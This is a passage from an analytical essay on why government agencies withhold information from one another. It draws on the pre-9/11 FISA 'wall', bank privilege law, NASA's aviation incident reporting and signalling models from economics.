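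|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | Keep |
| Clearer rules, so that he commits no breaches | +0.1 | Share |
| A safe harbour for both leaks and breaches | +0.5 | Share |
| A penalty of 40 for harmful silence, which inspectors trace half the time | +0.5 | Share |
| Credit of 30 for each success instead of 5 | +1.0 | Share |

A safe harbour is a promise that officials who share information in good faith and follow set steps will not be punished if the result is bad. The public can still be harmed, and officials who no longer share in the loss may become careless. In this example, the public would still gain if three reports in a hundred leaked, but not if four did.

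Clearer rules barely persuade the official to share the reports. If two leaked instead of one, he would go back to withholding them all, even though sharing would still leave the public 400 ahead. A clearer rule also helps only if it permits sharing.

The penalty for withholding information deters an official only if inspectors catch him in nearly four in ten of the cases where his silence does harm. That rate would be hard to reach, since investigators took four years to find Dwight's draft about Mihdhar's visa. An official who fears the penalty may also protect himself by forwarding everything, as officials were doing with dubious threat reports by 2004.

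Giving officials credit for sharing information avoids the need to catch those who withhold it. Sales suggests cash bounties as well as clearer law. But somebody has to decide which reports helped, and the recipient, who can best judge this, may prefer to keep the credit.

The whole result depends on his 40 being much larger than his 5. Nobody seems to have measured either.

### How the wall grew

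The "wall" that Jane cited began as a safeguard and is a well-documented case of officials stopping short of a legal limit. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a covert programme against domestic organisations and dissidents, and it tapped telephones unlawfully. After the scandals of the 1970s, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), under which a special court approves wiretaps on foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. A FISA warrant is in some ways easier to get than a criminal one. Judges read the act as allowing a wiretap only if its "primary purpose" was foreign intelligence, to stop the FBI from using FISA as a shortcut in ordinary criminal cases.

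Because nobody can observe a wiretap's purpose directly, the Justice Department judged it by how much intelligence agents talked to prosecutors. It reasoned that the more they talked, the more the wiretap would look like part of a criminal case. A mistake could lose the government its evidence, as happened in an influential 1980 case, when the court threw out everything collected after the investigation became mainly criminal.

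*Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe 2004), a monograph for the 9/11 Commission's staff that remained classified until 2009, describes how the limits on FBI agents' contact with prosecutors spread. In 1994 prosecutors charged Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, with spying for Moscow. Richard Scruggs ran the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, which takes the FBI's warrant requests to the special court. He worried that agents had consulted prosecutors so often that a judge might reject the evidence. Ames pleaded guilty, so no judge ruled on the question, but Scruggs began to control what agents could tell prosecutors. FBI headquarters told agents to get his office's permission before any such contact, and Deputy Director Robert Bryant warned them that breaking the rule was a "career stopper".

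The written procedures that Attorney General Janet Reno issued in July 1995 were milder. They required the FBI to notify the department's Criminal Division whenever an intelligence investigation found reasonable signs of a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could give advice but could not direct the investigation. Scruggs had wanted his office to be the gatekeeper, but the procedures did not give it that role, and they did not limit what FBI agents could tell one another. A separate memorandum from March 1995, signed by Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick, covered only two New York cases.

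An agent with evidence of a serious crime had a duty to share it with prosecutors. In practice, agents asked the FBI's lawyers, who sent them to the intelligence policy office, which usually advised against sharing. According to the 9/11 Commission, the office threatened to stop presenting the FBI's warrant requests if it could not control the flow of information to prosecutors. Even Bryant wrongly thought the procedures required the office's approval.

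Several people tried to correct the strict reading of the procedures. A June 1996 draft memorandum for Reno called that reading incorrect, but apparently she never issued it. The next year, a working group considered having her reaffirm the procedures but dropped the idea because she would in effect be adding "And I really mean it this time." In late 2000 she twice sent back a reform because the intelligence policy office would not agree to it.

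By then the special court had become stricter too. During 2000 it learned that many FBI applications had misdescribed the separation between intelligence and criminal cases. It ruled that agents needed its permission to share anything from wiretaps related to Osama bin Laden with prosecutors or with agents on related criminal cases. From November, everyone who saw FISA material had to sign a form acknowledging the limits. One FBI supervisor called the form "a contempt letter", and agents began to fear they would lose their jobs if any intelligence reached criminal investigators. In March 2001 the court banned a supervisory agent who had helped prepare faulty applications.

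Almost everyone involved added their own margin of safety to someone else's. In 1995, the Justice Department's lawyers advised that the statute did not clearly require the primary-purpose test, but that the department should be ready to meet it because courts would probably apply it. The intelligence policy office was much more cautious than the test required, and the agents were much more cautious than the office advised.

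The NSA did the same. In December 1999 Reno authorised surveillance of three people abroad, on condition that the resulting reports carry a restriction on sharing with criminal investigators. The restriction was a precaution in case someone later decided that the reports derived from FISA wiretaps. The NSA found it too complicated to work out which reports the condition covered, so it put the restriction on everything it wrote about bin Laden's network. The reports on Mihdhar therefore carried a restriction that Reno's order did not require.

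The wall also shows why a safe harbour is hard to create. Attorney General Reno's procedures allowed agents to share information, and sometimes required it, but Deputy Director Bryant could still influence their careers and the court could still refuse their warrants. Agents had little reason to rely on Reno's permission while Bryant was warning them against using it.

Turf also explains part of this history. Scruggs's office lost the argument over who should be gatekeeper and then took the role anyway, which looks like an agency extending its territory. But its lawyers also had something to fear. They saw themselves primarily as officers of the special court, and a rejected warrant would have been their failure, while hardly anyone would have been at fault if an agent and a prosecutor never talked.

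### Did the 1995 memoranda cause the failures of 2001?

Attorney General John Ashcroft told the 9/11 Commission in April 2004 that officials had withheld information because they feared punishment. Stuart Taylor's column *9/11* quotes him as saying that Jamie Gorelick, a deputy attorney general under Clinton, had helped to raise a wall that left intelligence agents "afraid to talk" with prosecutors or criminal investigators. Taylor objected that the wall's foundation was older than the Clinton administration.

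Grewe goes further and argues that neither document applied. The two cases in the March memorandum were over by 2001. The July procedures covered only the FBI's dealings with prosecutors over information from its own intelligence investigations. The information about Mihdhar came from the NSA and the CIA, and FBI agents needed it, not prosecutors. Jane could have asked for permission to share the NSA's reports at any time around the June meeting, but she did not ask until late August. When she got permission, she did not tell the *Cole* agent. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Grewe's conclusion that there was "no legal reason" to withhold the information.

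This is stronger evidence against blaming the memoranda than against blaming fear, because a frightened official obeys the rule he imagines. If officials had merely been confused, some of them should have shared too much. That seems to have happened before the court's crackdown, since the judges complained of lax sharing. But in the summer of 2001, after the contempt letters and the ban, the mistakes that Grewe describes all led to less sharing. In the Hoover Institution's *Skating on Stilts*, Stewart Baker, a critic of the wall, suggests that agents who went looking for Mihdhar risked the same censure as the banned supervisor. Grewe's evidence on this point is thinner, since it shows that Jane insisted the court had ordered the rules, but not that she was worried about her job.

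Fear only partly explains the case of Zacarias Moussaoui. In August 2001 a flight school in Minnesota reported that he knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. An FBI agent in Minneapolis suspected a hijacking plan, and immigration officers arrested Moussaoui for overstaying his visa. The agent needed either a criminal warrant or a FISA warrant to search his laptop. FBI headquarters advised that the evidence was too weak for a criminal warrant, so the Minneapolis office decided to seek a FISA warrant. Minneapolis wanted to open a criminal case as well, but headquarters told it not to because that might make the FISA court less willing to grant the warrant, although no rule forbade a criminal case. Minneapolis also asked headquarters to get permission for it to consult the local prosecutors, but headquarters did not act on the request.

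Headquarters ruled out a criminal case because it was worried about how a judge would react. When it then gave up on the FISA warrant, it lost its only reason to avoid the prosecutors, but nobody went back to them. The witnesses all said they just did not think of it. Perhaps the years of warnings had taught them not to, but by then sharing no longer carried the risk that had held them back.

### What happened when the law changed

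If officials withheld information only because they feared breaking the law, clear permission to share it should have ended the withholding. In October 2001 Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which required foreign intelligence to be only "a significant purpose" of a FISA wiretap and let prosecutors share grand jury and wiretap information with intelligence agencies. In May 2002 the FISA court unanimously rejected key parts of the Justice Department's new procedures. The department brought the first appeal in the court's history and won that November. The Homeland Security Act, also passed in 2002, directed agencies to exchange information relevant to domestic security.

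The FBI changed its internal practices substantially. It stopped labelling terrorism investigations as either intelligence or criminal, which removed the distinction that had kept the *Cole* agent out of the search. Agencies changed their dealings with one another much less. *Information Sharing*, a chapter in the 2005 report of a presidential commission on weapons intelligence, describes progress as "uneven and sporadic". In 2010, Sales reported a widespread sense that sharing was "going nowhere". He also cited an inspector general's 2009 finding that failing to collaborate had few, if any, consequences.

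These results rule out the simple version of the fear view, but they are not a clean test, because the permission to share was never entirely clear. *Mending Walls* (Sales, 2010) identifies other statutes that could still restrict sharing, including the Privacy Act and a law that limits the military's part in policing. *The FISA Wall and Federal Investigation* reports that one federal court later took steps that might have led to the wall's return. Congress had also changed what officials could share without doing much to change what they stood to gain or lose. The official in the invented example is in much the same position under clearer rules, and he favors sharing so narrowly that one more leak changes his mind.

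The Federation of American Scientists concluded that if the law was not the problem, changing it may not be the solution, but the Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information* reports that most experts thought new statutes essential. These views can both be right. Grewe doubted that the special court would have accepted serious reform without a new statute, so the law probably had to change to persuade the judges, but it took more than a new law to change how officials behaved. Some failures also had nothing to do with whether officials were allowed to share information. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI before September 2001 had no effective analytical programme and was poorly organised to distribute what it knew.

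### What the penalties protect

A government could remove the fear by removing the penalties, but the penalties exist for good reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the barriers between intelligence and police work arose from a determination to prevent government spying on Americans. Sales concedes that officials who stay well within the law are less likely to repeat abuses such as the FBI's wiretapping of Martin Luther King. The invented example did not count any harm from the four breaches. If each breach's harm to the public exceeded 175, sharing would do more harm than good, and the official would be right to be cautious. Health departments faced the same problem with privacy law during the pandemic.

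In *Mending Walls*, Sales answers that sharing can protect privacy, because an agency that receives a file does not need to conduct its own surveillance. This is plausible when both agencies would have investigated the same person, but sharing does not protect the privacy of someone the second agency would otherwise have left alone.

Sources also need protection. In *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, Byman (2025) points out that a careless disclosure can get an informant killed or ruin a collection system worth billions of dollars. He thinks the danger has grown because Russia and China are far better at penetrating other countries' services than al Qaeda was.

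Yet Byman also concludes that the United States has the balance wrong. He drew on more than 35 interviews with current and former American and allied officials and experts, who described agencies that punish improper sharing significantly and reward good sharing very little. A junior official who makes a well-meant decision risks discipline, and in rare cases prosecution, if someone later judges it a mistake. One foreign official doubted that a major would "get cover". The government has also been quicker to prosecute low-level leakers than senior ones.

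Fear of punishment helps to explain why orders from the top achieve so little, since an order does not protect the official who carries it out if the release goes wrong. A foreign intelligence officer told Byman that senior American officials regularly call for more sharing with allies, but little changes. Another said that a four-star general can order the release of everything, but "some guy in tennis shoes" in another office will stop it over a missing label.

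The interviews are limited evidence because they were anonymous and often focused on problems, and Byman gives no count of officials who suffered for sharing. Officials also have reasons other than fear to mark a document as closed to foreigners. The decision often falls to analysts with minimal training and many other duties, and the restrictive marking is the quickest choice. One foreign official told Byman that information from his own service had later received that marking. An American officer seems to have had little to fear from showing it to the people who had supplied it.

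## The view that confidentiality keeps information coming

Agencies learn many things only because someone chose to tell them. Informants, banks, pilots and foreign governments talk less if they expect what they say to hurt them. On this view, an agency that passes on what it heard in confidence gets more use out of the information now but hears less later, so withholding can benefit the whole government and not just the agency that holds the information.

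The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case about whether the public could learn the names of researchers who had worked for the CIA. The Court reasoned that many people might refuse to help the agency if they doubted it could keep the relationship secret. In a phrase that Sales quotes, it called sources and methods "the heart of all intelligence operations". But the case concerned disclosure to the public, and an informant who fears being named in a newspaper may not mind if the CIA tells the FBI. The main question is whether sources stop providing information when agencies share it with one another, or only when it is disclosed to the public and to enforcers.

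### What the source stands to gain and lose

Suppose a bank's lawyers find that its mortgage loan officers have been inventing borrowers' incomes, and they write a memorandum about it for the directors. Attorney-client privilege lets the bank keep the memorandum from its opponents in court, and the bank has to decide whether to show it to its supervisor.

If the bank is candid, the supervisor may help it fix the problem before the losses grow, may be more lenient than if an examiner had found the problem, and may trust the bank more next time. But the memorandum could also help a prosecutor charge the loan officers, give shareholders evidence for a lawsuit, or help a competitor lure away customers. Lambrakopoulos, Baker and Flinn, writing for banks that face enforcement actions and lawsuits at the same time, say that cooperation and confidentiality can seem contradictory objectives.

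With invented numbers, say that telling the supervisor is worth 10 to the bank and that the supervisor's own response will cost it 3 on average. The bank is then 7 ahead. Each further reader adds an expected cost, which is the chance that the reader acts on the memorandum multiplied by the loss if it does:

| Reader added | Chance it acts | Loss if it does | Expected cost | Bank's net gain so far |
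|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurer | 5% | 20 | 1 | 6 |
| Securities regulator | 10% | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| Prosecutor | 5% | 100 | 5 | −3 |
| Private litigants | 10% | 200 | 20 | −23 |

The bank would still share information if the insurer and either the securities regulator or the prosecutor could read it, but not if all three could. It would also stop sharing if litigants were the only ones who could read it. Its willingness to share therefore depends more on who the readers are than on how many there are.

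The number of agencies matters too, because even a harmless one can leak. If each extra agency has a 10 percent chance of letting the memorandum reach litigants, each one adds 2 to the bank's expected loss, a tenth of the 20 in the table. The bank could accept three such agencies but not four. A bank that can't tell where its memorandum will go may assume the worst.

Sharing can benefit the government even if it leads sources to report less. Suppose that each report is worth 1 to the holder and r to a recipient, and that sharing leads sources to cut their reports by a fraction d. For every report that sources would have made without sharing, the government gets 1 if it doesn't share and (1 − d)(1 + r) if it does. Sharing is therefore better when d is less than r/(1 + r). If a report is worth half as much to the recipient as to the holder, sharing is worthwhile unless sources hold back more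 than a third of their reports. If it is worth only a tenth as much, the limit falls to just over 9 percent.

Sharing is worse for the agency that holds the information than for the government as a whole, because the agency suffers the whole drop in its own reports and gets none of the recipient's benefit. If it considers only its own work, it will refuse to share at any d above zero. An agency can therefore be sincere about protecting its sources and still withhold far too much. The recipient is biased toward sharing, since it is better off with any report than with none.

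### Banks and their supervisors

A company that shows a privileged document to one outsider generally loses the privilege against everyone. Most federal appeals courts have refused to make an exception for documents given to government investigators. Under that rule, a bank that gave its memorandum to the supervisor could no longer use the privilege to withhold it from the litigants in the last row of the table.

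In 2006 Congress made an exception for bank supervision. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), when a person submits any information to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority in the course of supervision, the submission "shall not be construed as waiving, destroying, or otherwise affecting any privilege". The bank keeps its privilege against everyone except the agency that received the document. The provision does not protect a bank that gives the document directly to the SEC or a prosecutor.

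Another provision, 12 U.S.C. 1821(t), applies when the supervisor passes the document on. According to Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief*, a listed agency does not waive any privilege by sharing information with another listed agency or any other federal agency. The list includes the federal banking agencies, the National Credit Union Administration, the Farm Credit Administration and its insurance corporation, and the Government Accountability Office. Listed agencies can also share documents with the SEC and the Justice Department without waiving privilege, because both are federal agencies, though neither is on the list.

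These provisions protect a bank much better against litigants than against enforcers. A bank may still be able to claim its privilege against a prosecutor in court, but by then the prosecutor has read the memorandum. The Farm Credit Administration's regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, provides for giving examination reports to other federal agencies for confidential use in official investigations. In the invented example, Congress has removed the cost of 20 that came from litigants but left the cost of 5 that came from enforcers.

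The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010, was at first left out of both provisions. Banks worried that anything they showed the bureau would end up in court. The CFPB told them in January 2012 that they would not lose their privilege by sharing material with it, and put this in a rule that summer, *Confidential Treatment of Privileged Information* (2012). Its director, Richard Cordray, said in the announcement that the rule supported "the free flow of information". The agency's regulations, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), also preserve privilege when the CFPB passes material to state agencies.

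Lawyers weren't sure that courts would honour a promise the agency had made on its own authority. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, found little support in banking cases for the CFPB's position and raised the concern that the agency might release documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress settled the question of waiver that December with *H.R. 4014* (2012), which added the CFPB to the list in 1821(t) and amended 1828(x) to match. Comparing how much privileged material banks volunteered before and after that month would be a fair test of the confidentiality view, because the law changed while the agency stayed the same.

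Presnell on Privileges (2013), a lawyer's blog, doubted that the new protection was enough reason for a bank to volunteer anything. It also warned that companies would rely less on their lawyers if they feared that frank advice would later count against them. In that case, the directors might never ask for the memorandum, and the supervisor could not obtain it even with better protection for the documents it receives.

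Supervisors may also be able to demand the documents. They claim this power, but NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* disputes it. If the supervisors are right, confidentiality does little to keep information coming, because the bank has to hand over whatever they demand. It still has some effect, because an examiner has to know that a memorandum exists before he can demand it, and an unhelpful bank can answer only the exact question he asked.

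Federal courts have developed a separate protection, the bank examination privilege, which covers examiners' opinions and recommendations to a bank and the bank's responses. It does not cover plain facts, and a judge can override it for good cause. A federal appeals court explained in 1992 that supervision is a more or less continuous conversation in which managers must be forthcoming and examiners frank. Criminal law also protects the bank's customers by making it an offence for an examiner to disclose borrowers' names or the collateral for their loans to outsiders (OpenJurist, *18 USC 1906*).

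Another banking statute also guards against public release, in this case of information that foreign regulators supply. According to PolicyRisk's summary, an American banking agency generally does not have to disclose such information if the foreign regulator has stated in writing, in good faith, that public release would violate its own laws. Congress can still obtain the information, and so can a court in a case that the United States or the agency has brought.

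### Originator control and infrastructure data

An agency's promise of confidentiality does little to protect a source if the information reaches another agency that has made no such promise. Originator control extends the promise to the recipient. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, an agency that receives classified information may pass it to another agency without asking the originator, unless the originator has required prior consent and marked the document accordingly. Under the earlier rule, recipients had to ask every time.

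An informant who trusts the CIA does not also have to trust everyone with whom the FBI might share the information. But the agency that supplied the information decides alone when others need its consent to pass it on, and it does not have to show that a source asked for this protection. Sales notes that the intelligence reform law of 2004 called for fewer "unnecessary requirements for originator approval", and that a presidential order the same year told agencies to share terrorism information without such controls. Neither included a means of enforcement.

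Banking law contains a milder version. A provision published on GovInfo requires antitrust authorities that receive bank data to keep it confidential and to notify the agency that supplied it before passing it on. The supplier can then object or ask for limits. This preserves much of the protection and, unlike a marking on a document, makes the supplier explain why the data should be restricted.

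Congress made another promise of confidentiality in the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. Private companies own most American power plants, pipelines and telephone networks, and the government often learns about weaknesses in these systems only if the owners report them. A firm that voluntarily submits such information to the Department of Homeland Security can attach a short request for protection. The Act then exempts the information from the Freedom of Information Act and, if the firm submitted it in good faith, bars anyone from using it directly in a civil suit without the firm's written consent. The firm also keeps any privilege or trade-secret protection. An official who knowingly discloses the information without authority faces up to a year in prison and the loss of his job.

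However, the Act allows other federal agencies, states and cities to receive the information to protect infrastructure, and it allows investigators to use it to pursue a crime. Congress therefore tried to reassure firms mainly by keeping the information from the public and civil litigants, and it expected agencies to share it.

### Evidence from pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way six weeks earlier. The United pilots had told their company, but the warning had not reached the TWA crew.

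The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such incidents. It promised leniency, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their certificates. So in 1976 the FAA handed collection of the reports to NASA, which knew a good deal about aviation and had no power over pilots. This arrangement became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

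A pilot who has strayed from his assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA a report with his name and telephone number on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts can call him with questions. They then return the strip to him as proof that he reported, remove other details that might identify him, and share the substance of the report with the FAA, the airlines and the public.

Under a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still put a finding on the pilot's record. But it waives the fine or suspension if he reported the incident within 10 days, the violation was not deliberate, he had no other violation in the previous five years, and the incident did not show that he was unqualified to fly.

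NASA received roughly 400 reports a month in the early days. By its own count, it has now received more than two million, with about 100,000 a year recently. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

This is good evidence on the central question, because the FAA, which enforces the rules, can read the substance of the reports, and pilots keep sending them. They evidently don't mind the FAA knowing what happened, so long as it cannot learn from NASA who did it. For a source deciding whether to report, removing the name cuts the expected harm from each extra reader to almost nothing, however many readers there are.

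The totals don't show how much confidentiality contributes. The waiver also gives pilots a strong reason to report any mistake the FAA might already have noticed. Air traffic has grown, electronic forms have made reporting easier, and airlines now forward many reports from their own safety programmes. The FAA's first programme is the natural comparison, but it ran for only about a year. No one can count the pilots who still don't report their mistakes, either.

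The method also works only when the recipient doesn't need the name. The FAA can correct a confusing chart without knowing who misread it. The FBI could not have used a report to look for Mihdhar if the CIA had removed his name from it, though the CIA could have left out the name of the informant who recognised his associate.

### When enforcers are the recipients

Under Secure Communities, a federal programme started in 2008, the fingerprints that local police sent to the FBI after an arrest also went to the immigration authorities. The programme spread county by county, so researchers could compare counties that had joined with those that had not. Using national survey data, Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst found in *Immigration Enforcement and Public Safety* (2024) that Hispanic crime victims became about 30 percent less likely to go to the police.

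This is direct evidence that sharing information between agencies can stop people from providing it, even when the public sees none of what is shared. The police were passing on the fingerprints of people they had arrested, not reports from victims, so the victims seem to have reacted to what they feared the police might share. A narrow, lawful exchange can therefore deter people it does not cover from coming forward, and an agency cannot reassure them merely by pointing to the rules.

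Sources may keep reporting even when enforcers can see the information. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and police and prosecutors across the country can search the reports, yet banks filed about 4.6 million in fiscal 2023. A bank that fails to report risks a penalty, while the law protects it from being sued for reporting, and the unpleasant consequences fall mainly on its customers. The volume of reports shows that confidentiality from enforcers matters much less when the source must report and is reporting on somebody else. It does not prove that the reports are candid, since a bank can also protect itself by reporting transactions it does not really find suspicious.

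Legal protection does not always keep reports coming, either. A 2015 law shielded firms from lawsuits and public-records requests when they gave the government technical signs of cyberattacks. Yet the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of these signs passing through the department's automated system fell by more than 90 percent between 2020 and 2022. An important reason was that a federal agency stopped contributing, so the drop is poor evidence that firms lost confidence in the protection.

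The evidence favours a limited version of the confidentiality view. Sources have good reason to fear a recipient that can punish them, even if nothing becomes public. They have much less reason to fear a recipient that wants only the substance of what they know, unless that recipient is likely to leak it. For a spy inside a hostile government, even a tiny chance of a leak may be reason enough for fear, because he could lose his life.

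### Whose interest does confidentiality serve?

Confidentiality can serve the agency as much as the source. The bank examination privilege belongs to the agency, so the bank cannot waive it. The Mondaq article notes that courts have backed banking agencies that refused to let a bank disclose examination information. A bank that wants to publish a favourable report may therefore have to keep it secret to protect candour, even if the bank is willing to risk that candour.

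Defenders of the privilege give sensible reasons for keeping reports from the public, but these reasons hardly apply to sharing reports with another supervisor. If banks could publish good reports, depositors would suspect every bank that published nothing, and a weak bank might face a run while its supervisor was still trying to rescue it. Examiners might also soften their criticism if they expected it to appear in the newspapers.

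Another example may be the exemption of the Department of Homeland Security's infrastructure data from the common rules for sensitive information. If Sales is right that the department wanted to remain the only agency able to report on infrastructure, firms' need for confidentiality gave it a convenient justification.

Defenders reply that the department had made promises before the common rules existed. President Bush's 2008 memorandum justified the exemptions by citing agreements with private firms that the new rules did not fully accommodate. A firm that had volunteered information about its weaknesses under one set of rules might well have stopped if the government had later changed those rules. The department could also still share information while exempt from the common handling rules.

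The reply is somewhat persuasive, but the firms' fears can't justify all the withholding that Sales suspects. Under the 2002 Act, the department may give the data to another agency that will use it to protect infrastructure. If it refused such an agency, it would withhold more than Congress promised the firms.

Officials can hide many motives behind a legal objection. Congress set up the PM-ISE office in 2004 to improve the sharing of terrorism information. Its paper *A Legal and Policy Approach for Responsible Information Sharing* describes a familiar refrain of "there's a legal problem". Sometimes a statute or court order does forbid the exchange. In other cases the office found misunderstandings, or "turf issues masquerading as issues of agency legal authorities". It complained that agencies kept raising objections that others had already debunked.

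A recipient can test the holder's explanation without seeing the information by suggesting that the holder ask the source for consent, remove the source's name, or share under a binding promise not to pass the material on. A holder worried about its source should be willing to consider at least one of these. If it rejects them all and can't explain how sharing would harm the source, confidentiality is probably not its main reason for withholding. The OTS would have done badly on this test when it denied the FDIC access to Washington Mutual's loan files, since the law already let the two agencies share such material without waiving the bank's privilege.

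## The view that agencies withhold because they mistrust the recipient

On this view, an agency may refuse to share information because of what the recipient might do with it, even when the source would not mind. The recipient could leak the information, act on it too early, or use it for a mission that conflicts with the withholding agency's own.

Suppose a bank supervisor finds that a bank is short of cash and wants to give it a month to raise more. If the supervisor tells an agency whose job is to keep investors informed, that agency may insist on publishing the news, and frightened depositors may withdraw all the bank's cash within days. The supervisor is worried that the other agency will do its job by making the shortage public. It isn't worried about losing a source, because the bank has to supply its figures whatever happens.

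Such caution can be reasonable, because an agency cannot take information back once it has shared it. Suppose sensible use of the figures would bring the public 10 units of benefit, and early publication would do 100 units of harm. The supervisor should withhold the figures if it puts the chance of early publication above one in eleven. This view differs from the turf view because the supervisor would reach the same answer even if it cared nothing about credit or territory.

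Mistrust between agencies can outlast its original cause. The decision to withhold depends on a guess about the recipient, and an agency that never shares gets no evidence that its guess is wrong. The other agency notices that it receives nothing and may stop sharing in return.

If other agencies mistrust an agency because they fear leaks, it can improve its security, and if they doubt its competence, it can hire better staff. It can do much less if they distrust its aims, since it may be doing what Congress created it to do.

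### What a holder can credibly say

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much one party can tell another when their aims differ. In their model, the sender can say anything without penalty, and the recipient cannot check it.

To apply their standard example to banking, suppose the supervisor knows how sound a bank is on a scale from 0 to 1. A deposit insurer knows only that every value is equally likely. It must choose how much leeway to give the bank, also from 0 to 1. The insurer wants the leeway to equal the bank's soundness. The supervisor wants it to be 0.1 higher than the bank's soundness, and economists call this difference the bias. Each agency's loss is the square of the gap between the actual leeway and the leeway it wants.

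The supervisor cannot convey the number just by reporting it. If the insurer believed the supervisor's reports, a supervisor with a bank at 0.4 would report 0.5 to get the leeway it wants. The insurer would learn to subtract 0.1, the supervisor would then add 0.2, and soon the insurer could learn nothing from the reports.

The insurer can still believe the supervisor if the supervisor makes a less precise statement. Suppose the supervisor says only whether the bank is below or above 0.3. The insurer then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A supervisor whose bank is exactly at 0.3 wants a leeway of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it doesn't care which the insurer picks. It prefers 0.15 if its bank is weaker and 0.65 if its bank is stronger, so it has no reason to lie.

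The line between weak and strong banks has to be at 0.3. If it were at 0.5, the insurer would choose 0.25 for a bank reported as weak and 0.75 for a bank reported as strong. A supervisor with a bank at 0.45 would want the insurer to choose 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it would report the bank as strong even though the bank is below the line.

For any bias b, the line x must be where the supervisor's preferred leeway, x + b, is midway between the insurer's two choices, x/2 and (1 + x)/2. This gives x = 0.5 − 2b. At a bias of 0.25 the line reaches zero, and the supervisor can say nothing that the insurer should believe. With a small enough bias, the supervisor can credibly divide the scale into three or more ranges:

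| Bias | The most the holder can credibly say | Recipient's average loss | Recipient's loss if the holder decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact value | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | Below or above 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | Below or above 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.063 |

The supervisor is worse off too. At a bias of 0.1 its average loss is 0.041, but the loss would be only 0.01 if the supervisor always told the truth and the insurer always believed it. The supervisor would be willing to promise honesty, but it has no way to make the insurer believe the promise.

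The last column follows from a point the economist Wouter Dessein made in 2002. At every bias above zero in the table, the insurer would do better to let the supervisor choose the leeway than to decide for itself from vague statements. This holds until the bias exceeds about 0.29. It gives agencies a respectable reason to defer to a lead agency whose aims differ somewhat from theirs, provided the lead agency makes decisions.

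The table also shows only the best case. If the insurer ignores everything the supervisor says, the supervisor has no reason to say anything useful, and the insurer is then right to ignore the supervisor. Two agencies can get stuck in this pattern even when their aims are close.

The model fits an agency that shares its conclusions but withholds the details, as the OTS did with the FDIC when the two wanted different things for Washington Mutual. But it probably predicts too little honesty. When Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang ran the game in a laboratory in 2006, senders were more truthful and receivers more trusting than the theory predicts, although less information got through as the bias grew. Agencies also deal with each other repeatedly, so one that misleads another may suffer for it later.

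### When the holder can prove the facts

When a supervisor hands over loan files, the insurer can check them itself instead of taking the supervisor's word. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that the ability to verify information can reverse the result.

Suppose the supervisor always wants the bank to look as sound as possible, and can show or withhold the file but not forge it. If the insurer took silence to mean an average bank, at 0.5, every supervisor with a better bank would show its file. The banks whose files were still withheld would then average 0.25, so supervisors with banks above 0.25 would show theirs too. The remaining average would fall to 0.125, and so on until only the supervisor of the worst bank had nothing to gain from showing its file. A sceptical insurer therefore learns everything, however far apart the two agencies' aims are.

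The argument works only if the insurer knows that the supervisor has the file. If the supervisor might not have one, that could explain its silence, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose there is a three in four chance that the supervisor has a file. The insurer's best estimate for a bank it hears nothing about is then one-third, and a supervisor with a file will hide it if the bank is below that. If the chance is only one in two, the supervisor can hide every bank below 0.41. Even if the insurer is 99 percent sure that a file exists, the supervisor can hide banks below 0.09. The hidden banks are always the worst ones, which the insurer most needs to know about.

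A recipient cannot be sceptical of another agency's silence if it does not know what information exists. The FBI inferred nothing from the NSA's silence about Hazmi because it did not know the NSA had information on him. A list of what each agency holds would let the others infer more from silence, even if the list did not describe the contents.

The insurer must also be able to act on its scepticism, for example by charging the bank more when the supervisor withholds a file. If a statute or classification rule might forbid disclosure, the insurer can't tell whether the supervisor is hiding something or obeying the law.

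People are not always sceptical enough when others withhold information. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it or stay silent, and the other had to guess it. Players often stayed silent about low numbers, and the guessers then guessed too high.

### Studies of trust between agencies

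In a 1996 study, Sharon Dawes asked managers in New York State's government about sharing information with other agencies. About eight in ten considered it moderately or highly beneficial, but they also saw risks for their programmes and organisations. Officials can therefore sincerely favour sharing in general and still hesitate over a particular request, though a survey of attitudes cannot show how often this happens.

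Martin Lundin's *Explaining Cooperation* (2007) comes closer to separating the effects of trust and shared goals. He studied how Swedish municipalities and local offices of the national employment service worked together on programmes for the unemployed. Trust and shared goals each did little for cooperation without the other. This roughly fits Crawford and Sobel's model, in which goodwill can do little once goals diverge and communication can be useless even when goals are close. However, Lundin measured cooperation in general, and sharing information is only part of that.

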